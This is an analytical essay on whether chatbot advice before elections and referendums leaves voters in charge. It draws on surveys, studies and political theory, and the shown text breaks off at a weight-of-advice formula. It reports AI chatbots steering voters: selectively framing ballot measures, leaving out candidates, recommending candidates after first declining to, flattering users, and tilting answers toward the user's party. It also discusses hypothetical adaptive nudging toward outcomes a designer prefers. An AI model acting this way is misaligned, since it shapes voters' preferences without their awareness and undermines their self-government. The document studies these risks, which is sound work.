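# AI Advice Before Collective Decisions: Does "AI Advises, Humans Decide" Keep People in Charge?

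## Who asks AI for advice before voting, and what the dispute is about

AI voting advice is help from an AI system in deciding how to vote in an election, a referendum or an assembly. The system is usually a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It has no vote and cannot bind anybody, so the voter keeps the *final say*, the formal power to accept or reject the advice. People disagree about how much that power matters when the advice has already influenced the voter.

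One evening in September 2026, Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot for the US midterm elections with ChatGPT. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, he had the chatbot list every race, then told it that he usually votes Republican but picks a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. When he brought up immigration, where he leans left, it summarized Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement and added that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had less public material on the subject. Johnson thought the chatbot was "kind of a people pleaser", but he was satisfied, and with only the county commission left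 to research, he felt nearly ready to vote.

Johnson could have discarded all of this. But the record in front of him contained a lot about one candidate and little about the other, and ChatGPT had selected the material on both.

### Information, recommendation, delegation

Suppose a county asks its voters whether to borrow 40 million dollars for a new bus line. A chatbot gives *information* when it reports facts, such as how much the loan would add to a typical tax bill, where the buses would run, and who is campaigning on each side. It gives a *recommendation* when it tells a voter which option to choose, for example, "You have no car and you worry more about rent than about taxes, so vote yes." In *delegation*, the voter authorises the system to choose for her, and it votes yes or no according to a model of her preferences, perhaps without showing her the question. A system with that authority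 is an *AI proxy*.

These are differences of degree, and a real conversation can move between them. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude's summary presented the measure as a way to give candidates more funding choices, but the reporter, who had covered the topic for years, thought it was really about big money in politics. Claude made no recommendation, but its framing could still affect how a voter judges the measure.

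Information can just as easily become a recommendation. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists posed as New York voters and tried five chatbots, all of which at first declined to pick candidates. The journalists then said they were in a hurry and asked for the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. Claude returned one name per race. That answer literally describes where candidates stand, but to someone filling out a ballot it is also a list of whom to vote for.

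Copying such a list is not delegation, because the voter can stop at any line, but it may be *deference*, which means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser said so, without weighing the reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes some voters who came closer to deference than others. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to choose candidates because he no longer had time for the research he used to do, and said that he respected "its intelligence, I guess". Rikki Powers of Baltimore also used a chatbot to save work, but did some weighing of his own. He had Claude summarise each candidate, checked some of the links, and filled in his ballot on the spot. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours the time before.

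*Autonomy* is broader than deference. It means governing one's choices by reasons and values one can recognise as one's own. A voter who defers to advice on whom to elect county coroner, for reasons she could explain, loses no autonomy. She can still lose it without deferring, if she weighs every argument carefully but acts on a priority she would disown if she knew how she came to hold it.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

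Voters had automated advice long before chatbots. A *voting advice application* is a questionnaire that compares a user's answers with parties' recorded positions and ranks the matches. StemWijzer and Kieskompas do this in the Netherlands, and political scientists have spent years measuring what such tools do to votes. The designs differ in detail, but a simple version has four steps. Editors choose a set of statements. They record each party's position on every statement, say +1 for agreement, 0 for neutrality and −1 for disagreement. The user answers the same statements on the same scale. The program then adds up the gaps between the user's answers $u_i$ and the party's positions $p_i$:

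$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |u_i - p_i|$$

The largest possible distance over $n$ statements is $2n$, so the match is $1 - D/2n$, and the party with the highest match ranks first. The following invented example has three statements and two parties.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Make buses free | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
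| Hire more police | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 3 |

Party A wins with a match of 67%, against 50% for Party B. If the editors replaced the statement on buses with "Raise the property tax", which Party A supports and the voter and Party B oppose, the distances would become 4 for A and 2 for B. Party B would then win by 67% to 33%, even though neither the voter nor the parties had changed their positions.

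Many of these tools also let users mark a statement as especially important. If the voter in the second version gives rents double weight, both distances come to 4 out of a possible 8 and the parties tie. So the result depends on the voter's opinions, which issues are listed, and how much each one counts. Users of a voting advice application can at least see the list and the weights. Every user gets the same statements, and anyone can redo the calculation.

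### What changes with a chatbot

A chatbot has no list of statements, so the user writes the question and the model selects the issues relevant to the answer. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, had two models name a candidate in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the OpenAI model more often searched for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company, concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. The models' selection of issues has the same role as the editors' choice of statements, but no editor makes it and no list is published. Parikh used the developers' interface and demanded a single name, so his test doesn't reproduce what an ordinary user sees, but he argues that the same leanings would appear in looser conversations about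 issues.

A general chatbot also works without a fixed table of party positions. It draws on its training and whatever it finds on the web that day. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026 with common voter questions in three states. It found no factual errors, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, largely because of Arizona's crowded and shifting field. A chatbot can't match a voter with a candidate it leaves out. Language models can avoid this gap. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that its developers tied to data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. With open chatbots the matching can go badly wrong, and the Dutch data protection authority has warned voters against using them.

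A voting advice application returns a ranking that shows the runner-up, whereas a chatbot typically returns one fluent answer, and the user has to ask what it left out.

She can ask questions, and the follow-up conversation is probably the biggest difference. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports on a Yale study in which about 2,500 people, all at least weekly chatbot users, talked to four chatbots about their Senate races in October 2026. Most wanted basic information; 36% asked for help in choosing. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers noted that a chatbot's questions affect what users reveal about themselves, and through that the recommendation. In the worked example, this would be a questionnaire that picks its next statement based on the last answer.

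Recommendations appear to be much rarer when people ask set questions. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people send identical election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The two studies may have counted recommendations differently, but much of the gap plausibly arises because users explain themselves at length in conversation. The Princeton team also compared answers with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This shift is very small, but it means two people can ask the same question and unknowingly get answers with different emphases.

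### How many people ask

Surveys of how many voters ask AI for advice measure different things, and much of the variation in their figures comes from how the question is worded. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, writes that before the UK local elections of May 2026 one voter in seven was open to using chatbots to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. Both numbers match a survey of 2,137 UK adults by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, in *How AI is shaping elections*. In that survey, 4.5% said they had used AI to help them decide who to vote for in "an upcoming election", which may not have meant the local ones, and 14.1% were open to doing so in the future. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot before, so they may be more familiar with AI than the general public.

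Actual use was somewhat higher in a Scottish survey taken after that month's Scottish Parliament election. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* reports that 7% of respondents said they had used a chatbot to help them decide who to vote for, and 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election.

The Dutch figure of one in ten is about intentions. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, a university consortium asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for advice on political candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% said likely, 13% maybe and 77% unlikely. Advice on "election issues" covers much more than whom to vote for. The consortium's extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens also looks too high, because that is about a tenth of the whole Dutch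 population, including children.

About half of U.S. adults used AI chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But when Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on October 12–18, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, with researchers from the Carter Center found that 40% of respondents had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier (Lebanon24, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*). The increase could be due to last-minute research on the ballot or to a noisy sample. Pew surveyed the public again on November 9–15, after the vote, but *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm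 Results* (Matsa, 2026) covers how people followed the results, so it remains unclear how many took AI advice before voting.

In most of these surveys, young people are more willing to ask AI for voting advice. In the Netherlands, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those 55 and older. In Scotland, 13% of 16- to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. However, Yousefi and colleagues found no significant age differences in the use of chatbots for political information.

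Asking AI for help with the vote itself is still uncommon, at around one person in twenty in the British surveys. That figure doesn't show how many votes changed as a result.

### The dispute

"AI advises, humans decide" is the claim that people stay in charge of a collective decision as long as they are free to reject the AI's advice. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University expressed a similar view when she told Marketplace that people should be using AI to question their own views, "not telling it to decide for you". The objection is that advice can change what voters want even when they are free to reject it. Whoever or whatever shapes the advice can then influence the result, even though every voter still has the final say.

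In the objection, *preference shaping* means changing what a person wants or considers important, rather than telling them how to get what they already want. In the worked example, whatever persuaded the voter to give rents double weight would be preference shaping. *Steering* means moving a collective outcome in one direction by influencing the people who decide, whether or not anyone intends it. The dispute already has legal consequences. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026, which Erikson thinks goes too far.

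People take four positions in this dispute. Defenders of the final say hold that a voter's decision is still her own if she can refuse advice, whoever she has listened to. Critics who worry about preference shaping reply that being able to refuse matters little if the advice has already changed the standard she would use to judge it. Others defend asking for advice as an exercise of autonomy, because the voter picks the adviser, sets the criteria and uses the answer for her own ends. A fourth group would rather have people openly delegate to an AI proxy with a stated mandate than defer to a chatbot and still call it advice.

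## The case that a human final say is enough

Defenders of the final say rarely spell out their argument. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A voter can refuse any advice that an AI system gives her.
2. Someone who can refuse advice is responsible for the choice she makes after hearing it.
3. A decision that responsible people make is their own.
4. So when people consult AI before a vote, the decision stays with them.

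Premise 1 seems true. A chatbot can't mark a ballot, and a voter who asked for a list of names can ignore all of them. Premise 3 is close to what most people mean by self-government. The argument depends most on premise 2, which goes from a fact about power (the voter could have said no) to a claim about responsibility (she is answerable for the choice). If someone can be free to refuse and still not be responsible, the conclusion doesn't follow. "Responsible" also has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and it isn't obvious that it does.

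### Counsel and command

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that advice leaves the hearer free. He noticed that people confuse orders with advice because both can be phrased as "do this". Someone giving a *command* offers no reason except that he wants the thing done, while someone giving *counsel* argues that it would benefit the hearer. Hobbes concludes that a man can have a duty to obey a command, for instance because he promised to, but never a duty to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it is his own.

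This reason doesn't quite fit voting, because the whole county suffers if a voter ignores good advice and helps elect a crooked sheriff. But a defender can answer that this gives the voter, at most, a duty to her neighbours to vote with care, not a duty to obey the chatbot.

Hobbes adds that counsel becomes command once the hearer has promised to follow it. This promise distinguishes the stricter forms of delegation from deference. A voter who copies Claude's list has promised nothing, but a citizen who promises in advance to accept whatever her AI proxy decides has given up the freedom that premise 1 describes.

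Hobbes's most useful line for premise 2 is that "he that demandeth counsel is author of it". He means that whoever asks for advice has allowed the adviser to say what he thinks best, and so can't fairly punish him for the answer. This is narrower than premise 2, since it concerns blame for the advice and not for the vote, but it still helps the defenders. Adam Johnson, the designer in West Virginia, opened the conversation with ChatGPT and set the criteria himself, so it would be odd for him to complain afterwards that the advice had been imposed on him.

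Hobbes was wary of advisers, though. His definition of counsel depends on what the counsellor professes, "whatsoever he intendeth", so even selfish advice counts as counsel and creates no duty. He thought a good counsellor has no interests that conflict with the hearer's, knows the subject from long study, and reasons plainly instead of stirring up passions. He distrusted *exhortation*, his word for counsel that the speaker presses hard, and thought it belonged in front of crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. A chatbot user can interrupt too, but she will find it much harder to check whether the company behind the chatbot has a stake in her vote.

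### Experts supply means, politicians choose ends

Hobbes's counsellor may recommend an action. In his lecture to students, *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber allowed university teachers much less. A teacher can tell students what means a goal requires and what side effects to expect. If they find the means repugnant, he can show them that they have to accept the means or give up the goal. He can also point out which deeper convictions a position follows from. But he can't tell them which goal to pick, because science can't settle a conflict between ultimate values, and a teacher who tries becomes a demagogue.

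On the bus loan, an adviser who kept to Weber's rule could say that the new line requires the loan, that the loan raises taxes, and that a voter who wants both the buses and a lower tax bill must give up one of them. He would not tell the voter to vote yes. But Weber didn't think sticking to facts was automatically fair. He called letting "the facts speak for themselves" the most unfair way to put a political position across to students. They had to sit in silence with nobody there to contradict the teacher, while chatbot users can at least reply.

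Political scientists apply the same division of labour to governments and call it the *decisionist model*. Politicians have the last word on whether to use expert knowledge, and they decide by their own values. Schenuit (2017), in *Modelle wissenschaftlicher Politikberatung auf dem Prüfstand*, finds a similar view in Machiavelli, whose wise prince picks clever people, questions them about everything and then makes up his own mind. In 1961 the sociologist Helmut Schelsky described the reverse, a *technocratic model* in which politicians merely carry out what experts have determined. "AI advises, humans decide" is the decisionist model applied to voters who take advice from a chatbot instead of politicians who take advice from experts.

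Jürgen Habermas wanted a continuing critical exchange between the two sides instead. The sociologist Peter Weingart complained that the decisionist model lacks rationality and the technocratic model lacks legitimacy. Defenders of the final say can accept Weingart's point because they are arguing about whose decision it is, and an ill-informed decision can still be the voter's own.

Advice without any values may not be worth having. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, gives the example of Germany's Radiation Protection Commission, which in 2001 refused to recommend lower limits on mobile phone radiation as a precaution because it considered the desirable level of protection a political question. Carrier thinks this refusal made its advice politically useless. He suggests that advisers state the social goal they are assuming, work out several policy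 packages for different goals, and leave the choice between them to politics.

A chatbot can easily give advice that depends on the voter's goal, such as "If rents matter most to you, vote yes; if taxes do, vote no." This is useful to the voter and lets her choose the goal. ChatGPT offered Johnson something similar when it proposed to compare candidates on criteria he chose. This kind of advice probably best supports the defenders' case, provided that the voter already has a goal of her own.

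### An adviser with no office, vote or sanction

Defenders think that AI suits the adviser's role better than many people do. A chatbot holds no office, so it has no authority to give orders. It also has no vote and no way to punish anyone who ignores its advice. An employer, a landlord or a father-in-law may offer political advice too, and might later punish a voter who ignores it. ChatGPT won't find out how someone voted unless they tell it.

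All this shows that a chatbot doesn't coerce voters. But a swindler also has no office or power to punish, and he gets his way by deceiving people who are free to refuse. So the defenders' case also depends on the advice being reasonably honest, which a chatbot's inability to punish doesn't guarantee.

Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, comes close to the defenders' view but adds a condition. He argues that democracy gets its legitimacy from how people decide rather than from what they decide, so AI may augment the process but never replace it, and it "cannot bestow legitimacy" on the result. He also wants AI tools to be loyal to their users, even against the interests of the companies that build them, and he fears that current business models discourage this. This condition is essentially Hobbes's rule about conflicts of interest, and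 someone who holds it wouldn't be satisfied with a final say alone.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 34-chapter handbook whose contributors also want AI to assist human judgment without replacing it. That standard requires more than a human final say, because a voter who copies a list of names keeps her final say but hasn't used her own judgment on any of the races.

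### What people say they want

Many people seem to share the defenders' intuition. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It asked what kind of help they wanted with decisions in several civic areas. In each of the four areas below, more people chose AI than chose humans.

| Area | Prefer AI help | Prefer human help |
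|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Online content rules | 40.9% | 22.2% |

They were much less willing to give up the decision. Asked how to handle community decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. People apparently dislike handing the decision to anyone, whether an AI or another person. A low opinion of AI doesn't explain this, because 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

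The Project distinguishes *democratic surrender* from *democratic empowerment*. In surrender, AI takes over part of the decision, either deciding for people or representing them in deliberation. In empowerment, it explains, translates, summarises and shows people how a decision would affect them, and they make the final choice. In total, 65.8% of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. The Project admits that the line between the two isn't absolute. For example, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place.

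The Project recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, and says its poll isn't nationally representative; 67% of respondents were under 35. Its write-up also paraphrases the questions about help, so respondents may have pictured anything from a summary of the budget to advice on how to vote. Recommendations don't fit neatly on either side of the contrast, since a chatbot that names a candidate has done more than explain but hasn't decided anything. The survey also measures what people want, so it doesn't measure whether keeping the final say is enough to stay in charge.

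### Better than a guess

Defenders also argue that advice improves decisions. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues suggest in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that AI may help voters learn about the issues that concern them most and which parties best represent their interests. The natural comparison is with what voters would do without that help, which in a county coroner's race is often to guess or leave the choice blank.

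Suppose 1,000 people vote on the bus loan and 400 of them would otherwise toss a coin. On average, 200 of the 400 will pick the option they would have chosen after studying the question. If a chatbot points 70% of them to that option and they follow it, the number rises to 280. The chatbot doesn't have to be excellent for this to work, but it does have to beat the coin. (Coin tosses also tend to cancel out across an electorate, and a chatbot's mistakes may not.)

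Summerfield and colleagues cite an earlier test in which over half of the AI models' replies to practical questions about voting in the US were inaccurate. States United found no factual errors in its 2026 test, although ChatGPT left out many candidates. The two tests used different questions, but the defenders' claim looks more plausible now than it did in 2024.

Personalised AI advice may bring in people who would otherwise stay out of community decisions. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked about an AI report on what a community decision would mean for the respondent's household, 77.2% said that getting one would make them more likely to take part. Actual participation would probably rise by much less, because people tend to overestimate their future good behaviour. Nearly half also said that one of the main things stopping them was that their view wouldn't change anything,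 which a report can't fix.

### When refusing costs hours

Rikki Powers of Baltimore filled in his ballot with Claude's help. Researching it without Claude would have taken him about 19 more hours, so he may not have had a realistic option to refuse its advice.

Premise 2 is too simple as it stands. A man with a gun to his head can refuse to hand over his wallet, but nobody holds him responsible for the loss if he hands it over. So the power to refuse isn't always enough to make someone responsible. It also matters how bad the consequences of refusing would be.

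Defenders reply that a hard alternative is still an alternative, and that the difficulty existed before AI. Unlike the robber, who makes refusing dangerous, Claude didn't make Baltimore's ballot long. If Powers turns down its advice, he can still do the research, ask a friend, vote the party line or skip some races, as he could before. He can also refuse in part, by checking a few links (as he did) or striking out one name.

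This seems right as an answer to the charge of coercion, but it assumes that the old options stay as good as they were. If local newspapers and printed voter guides lost their readers to chatbots and closed, independent research would take longer than it used to, and AI would be responsible for the extra time.

Refusing advice is also different from knowing when to refuse it. Voting against the advice takes no time, but finding out whether it is wrong takes hours, and how often people manage to overrule AI is an empirical question. A defender can compare the voter to someone who signs a contract without reading it and is still bound by it, because she could have read it. Premise 2 therefore holds if "responsible" means answerable. This matters because Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI will blur who made the final decision when policies fail, and they mention an airline that tried to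 blame its chatbot for bad customer advice. Under premise 2, an official who was free to reject the advice can't use that excuse.

But premise 3 needs more than this. The signer has to honour the clause on page 40, yet few people would say it expresses what she wanted. In a secret ballot, nobody will even ask the voter to answer for her choice. Her vote needs to express what she wants, and she can have full power to refuse and still cast a vote that doesn't.

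## The case that advice shapes what people want without being imposed

Critics who doubt that having the final say keeps people in charge make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that advice can shape what people want even when nobody is forced to follow it. The second is that advice nobody ever goes against has become the decision, even if it is still formally called advice.

Either claim can be true without the other. A tired committee member may defer to whatever an AI system recommends while her own priorities stay the same. A voter may come to care most about rents because of a long talk with a chatbot, then reject its recommendation on the bus loan because she thinks it misjudged the loan's effect on rents.

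### Power without a conflict

The best-known theory behind the claim that advice shapes what people want comes from the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974. Lukes starts with the political scientist Robert Dahl, who studied power in New Haven in the 1950s by looking at who won open disputes over urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, which seemed to show that no single elite ruled. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also have power when they keep a dispute from reaching a vote. Dahl's method would miss a property developer who quietly got the bus loan struck from the ballot.

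But Bachrach and Baratz still required a grievance, so somebody had to want the buses and fail to get a hearing. Lukes drops this requirement and adds a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people want so that no conflict appears. He calls this "the supreme exercise of power". If residents have come to see bad buses as a fact of life, nobody demands a new line, and a researcher looking for conflict will report a consensus.

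Lukes's account of power over what people want fits AI advice fairly well. He lists control of information and the mass media among the ordinary forms of this power, so it doesn't require brainwashing. It can also work through institutions and habits without anyone planning it. A chatbot that emphasizes taxes because of an accident in its training could influence a county's decision as effectively as one whose maker opposed buses.

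For Lukes, though, one party exercises power over another only when it affects the other in a way contrary to her interests. A chatbot that gets a voter to care about lead in the school's water pipes has shaped her preferences but hardly harmed her. A critic who borrows from Lukes therefore has the difficult task of saying what the voter's real interests are, even when she doesn't express them herself. Lukes thinks evidence can support or refute such claims, but he also accepts that any use of the word "power" depends on values, and opponents will suspect the critic of replacing the voter's politics with his own. It is easier to ask what the voter would have wanted without the advice, but the answer could show only that the chatbot steered her, not that it harmed her.

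Lukes also discusses Adam Przeworski, who doubts that large numbers of people can hold false beliefs for long, because an ideology has to serve their interests in daily life. After the vote, residents will see the buses and the tax bill, but not what would have happened if the county had voted the other way, so a mistake about the loan could last for a long time.

### Facts change goals

People who defend humans' final say can reply that an adviser who only suggests means does not change the voter's ends, as in the decisionist model. Jürgen Habermas rejected this division of labour in the 1960s. His essays appeared in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* lists the book among his critical studies of contemporary society and its technocratic structures.

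Habermas argued that people can't settle their goals first and look for means afterwards. A goal like "better transport" stays vague until someone knows what is possible and what it costs. A voter who learns that 40 million dollars would pay for either one new bus line or several years of free fares may discover that she cares less about speed than about what it costs to get to work. Values also affect which facts are available, because they influence what experts study. A county that has only ever measured traffic jams can tell voters what the buses would do for drivers, but not much about what they would do for people without cars.

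In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks (2025) makes a related argument that preferences "are formed in the process of governance, not just counted". She is responding to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whose book *Rewiring Democracy* describes democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. If she is right, whether people are in charge depends on how their preferences were formed as well as whether they were counted accurately.

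This seems correct, but it proves less than critics might hope. If facts always affect goals, a good librarian also shapes what people want, and a voter could avoid being influenced only by learning nothing. Habermas's own remedy was public discussion, which changes what people want and is meant to. So it is nearly a truism that advice forms the will. The real disagreement is over which influences leave a voter in charge. Defenders of asking for advice would add that she can make a preference her own by endorsing it.

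### Five routes on the bus loan

Suppose the county has 100,000 households and would repay the 40 million dollars over 20 years at 4% interest. A voter asks a chatbot what she should know about the measure. Even if every sentence of the answer is true, the answer can influence her in five ways.

The chatbot has to say what the choice is. The ballot offers yes and no, but a no vote could leave the county without new buses, or it could lead to a smaller loan next year or a bus line funded by parking fees. If the chatbot leaves out the smaller loan and the parking fees, a voter who wants buses will think she has to vote yes.

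A chatbot also has to choose which considerations to mention. It might cover taxes, traffic and rents near the stops, but leave out noise or the jobs that people without cars could reach. Another chatbot might choose differently, as the two models in Convovo's test did, so two voters with the same opinions could end up weighing different reasons.

Order matters because people stop reading before the end. The legal scholar Karen Yeung points out in *'Hypernudge'* (2016) that web searchers can go through hundreds of thousands of results but are likely to visit only those on the first page or two. Order should matter less in a chatbot's answer, which is much shorter and which many users probably read in full. But they may still judge the rest of the answer against its opening point.

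In the polling booth, the voter is most likely to remember the summary sentence. On these terms, the loan costs each household about 29 dollars a year, or about 589 dollars in total, including 189 in interest. Both figures are correct, but a summary that ends with 29 dollars will probably leave a different impression from one that ends with 589.

Finally, the chatbot may suggest a criterion, for example by saying that the main question is whether the county can afford more debt. She may have started by thinking about her daughter's trip to work. If she gives the buses 3 points in favour and the taxes 2 points against, she votes yes. If the talk of debt leads her to count the taxes double, they outweigh the buses 4 to 3 and she votes no, although she has learned nothing new about the loan.

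An AI shapes preferences most clearly when it suggests a criterion for making the decision. If it leaves out an option, such as parking fees, it mostly changes what a person believes, and a friend can correct that by mentioning the option. But if the person adopts a new priority, facts won't correct it, because it isn't a factual error. Critics who count every slanted summary as preference shaping make their claim easier to prove but less worrying, because it then includes errors that facts can correct.

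Someone who checked the chatbot's answer line by line might find nothing wrong with it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe a similar problem with chatbots that imitate care. Each reply may be warm and appropriate by itself, but a series of exchanges can harm the user. One risk they list is that the system ends up making the user's decisions, or shapes them without the user noticing. But they write about distress and attachment, not elections, and the harm they describe comes from repeated exchanges, while a voter might ask only one question about a ballot measure.

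### When the advice adapts to the voter

In a longer conversation, the chatbot can respond to what the voter says. Yeung's theory is useful here. It starts from the *nudge*, a way of arranging a choice that changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake nudges its customers toward fruit. The arrangement is the same for every customer and does not change.

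A *hypernudge* is a nudge that keeps adjusting to the individual's behaviour and to trends in the whole population, while sending data back to the designer. Yeung's example is Google Maps, which gives a driver who ignores a suggested turn a new route based on her current position and live traffic data. The person makes every decision herself, yet Yeung thinks this kind of soft power is extraordinarily strong.

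A chatbot can similarly adjust its arguments, talking about rents if the voter says she doesn't care about debt. Whether this is a service or a problem depends largely on who chose the goal. A driver tells Google Maps where she wants to go, so the new route helps her get there. Yeung worries about systems that guide people toward what the designer prefers, usually for profit. A chatbot that kept looking for an argument that would get a yes vote would fit her description.

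Yeung's theory explains how a chatbot could steer voters, but she was writing about search engines and news feeds, and her argument doesn't show that any chatbot does so or that chatbot makers want particular votes. Many nudges also work by bypassing deliberation, whereas a chatbot mostly offers reasons that the voter can examine.

### When nobody goes against the advice

The claim about decisions doesn't require any change in what people want. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, though people may keep a formal role. He borrows a distinction from the debate on military drones, where a weapon with a human *in the loop* needs a human command, while one with a human *on the loop* acts by itself unless someone overrides it.

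His example is Amazon, which used an algorithm to stock some of its warehouses. The algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers can't find anything without the route the algorithm plots for them. Even if nobody forbids them to choose their own route, they no longer have the knowledge to do it.

Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure for public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms limits both and so threatens legitimacy. He thinks this threat can "sneak up on us", because people adopt each system for a good reason, such as catching more tax evaders. Those benefits also make him doubt that resisting the systems is the right response.

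Danaher's argument is about opacity and lost participation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's wants changing. It concerns public bodies that use algorithms to make or enforce rules, whereas in a referendum every voter still takes part. Voters who take AI advice may lack the understanding he requires, though. Danaher says that a rough idea of how a system works isn't enough, and that people must be able to examine the factors behind its results. Both a voter who copies a chatbot's list of names and one who has voted the party line for thirty years may fail this test.

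Andrew Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, makes a more recent version of this argument in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, a 2025 essay in *Noema*. He argues that democracies already run on a "paradigm of deference". Citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts, so they are used to handing over their judgment. AI makes deferring more convenient, and people tend to trust it because a statistical model seems less biased than a person.

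In Sorota's account, overworked government officials welcome a system that looks objective, and its recommendation becomes "the default, then the rule". Clerks who could override it seldom do, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota's example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to track welfare benefits, which led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families.

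He sees early signs of the same habit among ordinary users. He cites a Pew study which found that people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI summary above its search results, and often end their search there. He argues that when they accept the summary, they also accept what the algorithm has treated as important.

The story about the clerk is plausible, but only part of it applies to voters. A clerk with a manager and a backlog is under pressure to follow the AI's advice, but nobody in the polling booth discourages a voter from ignoring ChatGPT. She could still lose the habit of doing her own research, and after relying on a chatbot for three ballots, she might not know how to research the fourth. Sorota doesn't measure whether or how quickly this happens to voters. He also doesn't oppose AI in politics, and he praises Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, which analyses public comments to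 find where citizens agree and disagree but doesn't recommend policies.

### Why constant agreement proves nothing

Suppose a county transport committee has followed its AI adviser on 100 proposals in a row. A critic will say the adviser is now in charge, while a defender will say the committee has a good adviser. The record fits both explanations and at least two others. To tell them apart, we would need to know what members thought before they saw the advice and what they would do if the advice were bad.

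| Explanation | Members' views before the advice | If someone plants bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is right, and members work out the same answers | Mostly match it | They probably reject it |
| The adviser has learned the members' views | Mostly match it | They reject it if it conflicts with their views |
| The members defer | Often differ from it | They follow it |
| The advice has changed the members' views | Often differ from it at first | They follow it if it fits their new views |

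These explanations can also overlap, since an adviser may be right and change people's views by giving them good reasons. The committee can't use written views alone to tell a correct adviser from one that repeats the members' opinions, because in both cases the advice matches those views from the start. To tell them apart, it needs questions whose answers it can check later, such as how many passengers a bus line will carry in its first year.

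So the claim that unopposed advice has become the decision is too strong, because the members might have chosen the same things without the adviser. A better test is whether the group would have followed the adviser even if it had recommended the opposite. Dahl similarly held that anyone who claims an elite rules a city should find cases where the elite's preferences conflict with those of other groups, and check whether the elite regularly wins. With an adviser, the useful cases are those where its advice differs from what people thought beforehand.

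When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move. The *weight of advice* is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final view} - \text{first view}}{\text{advice} - \text{first view}}$$

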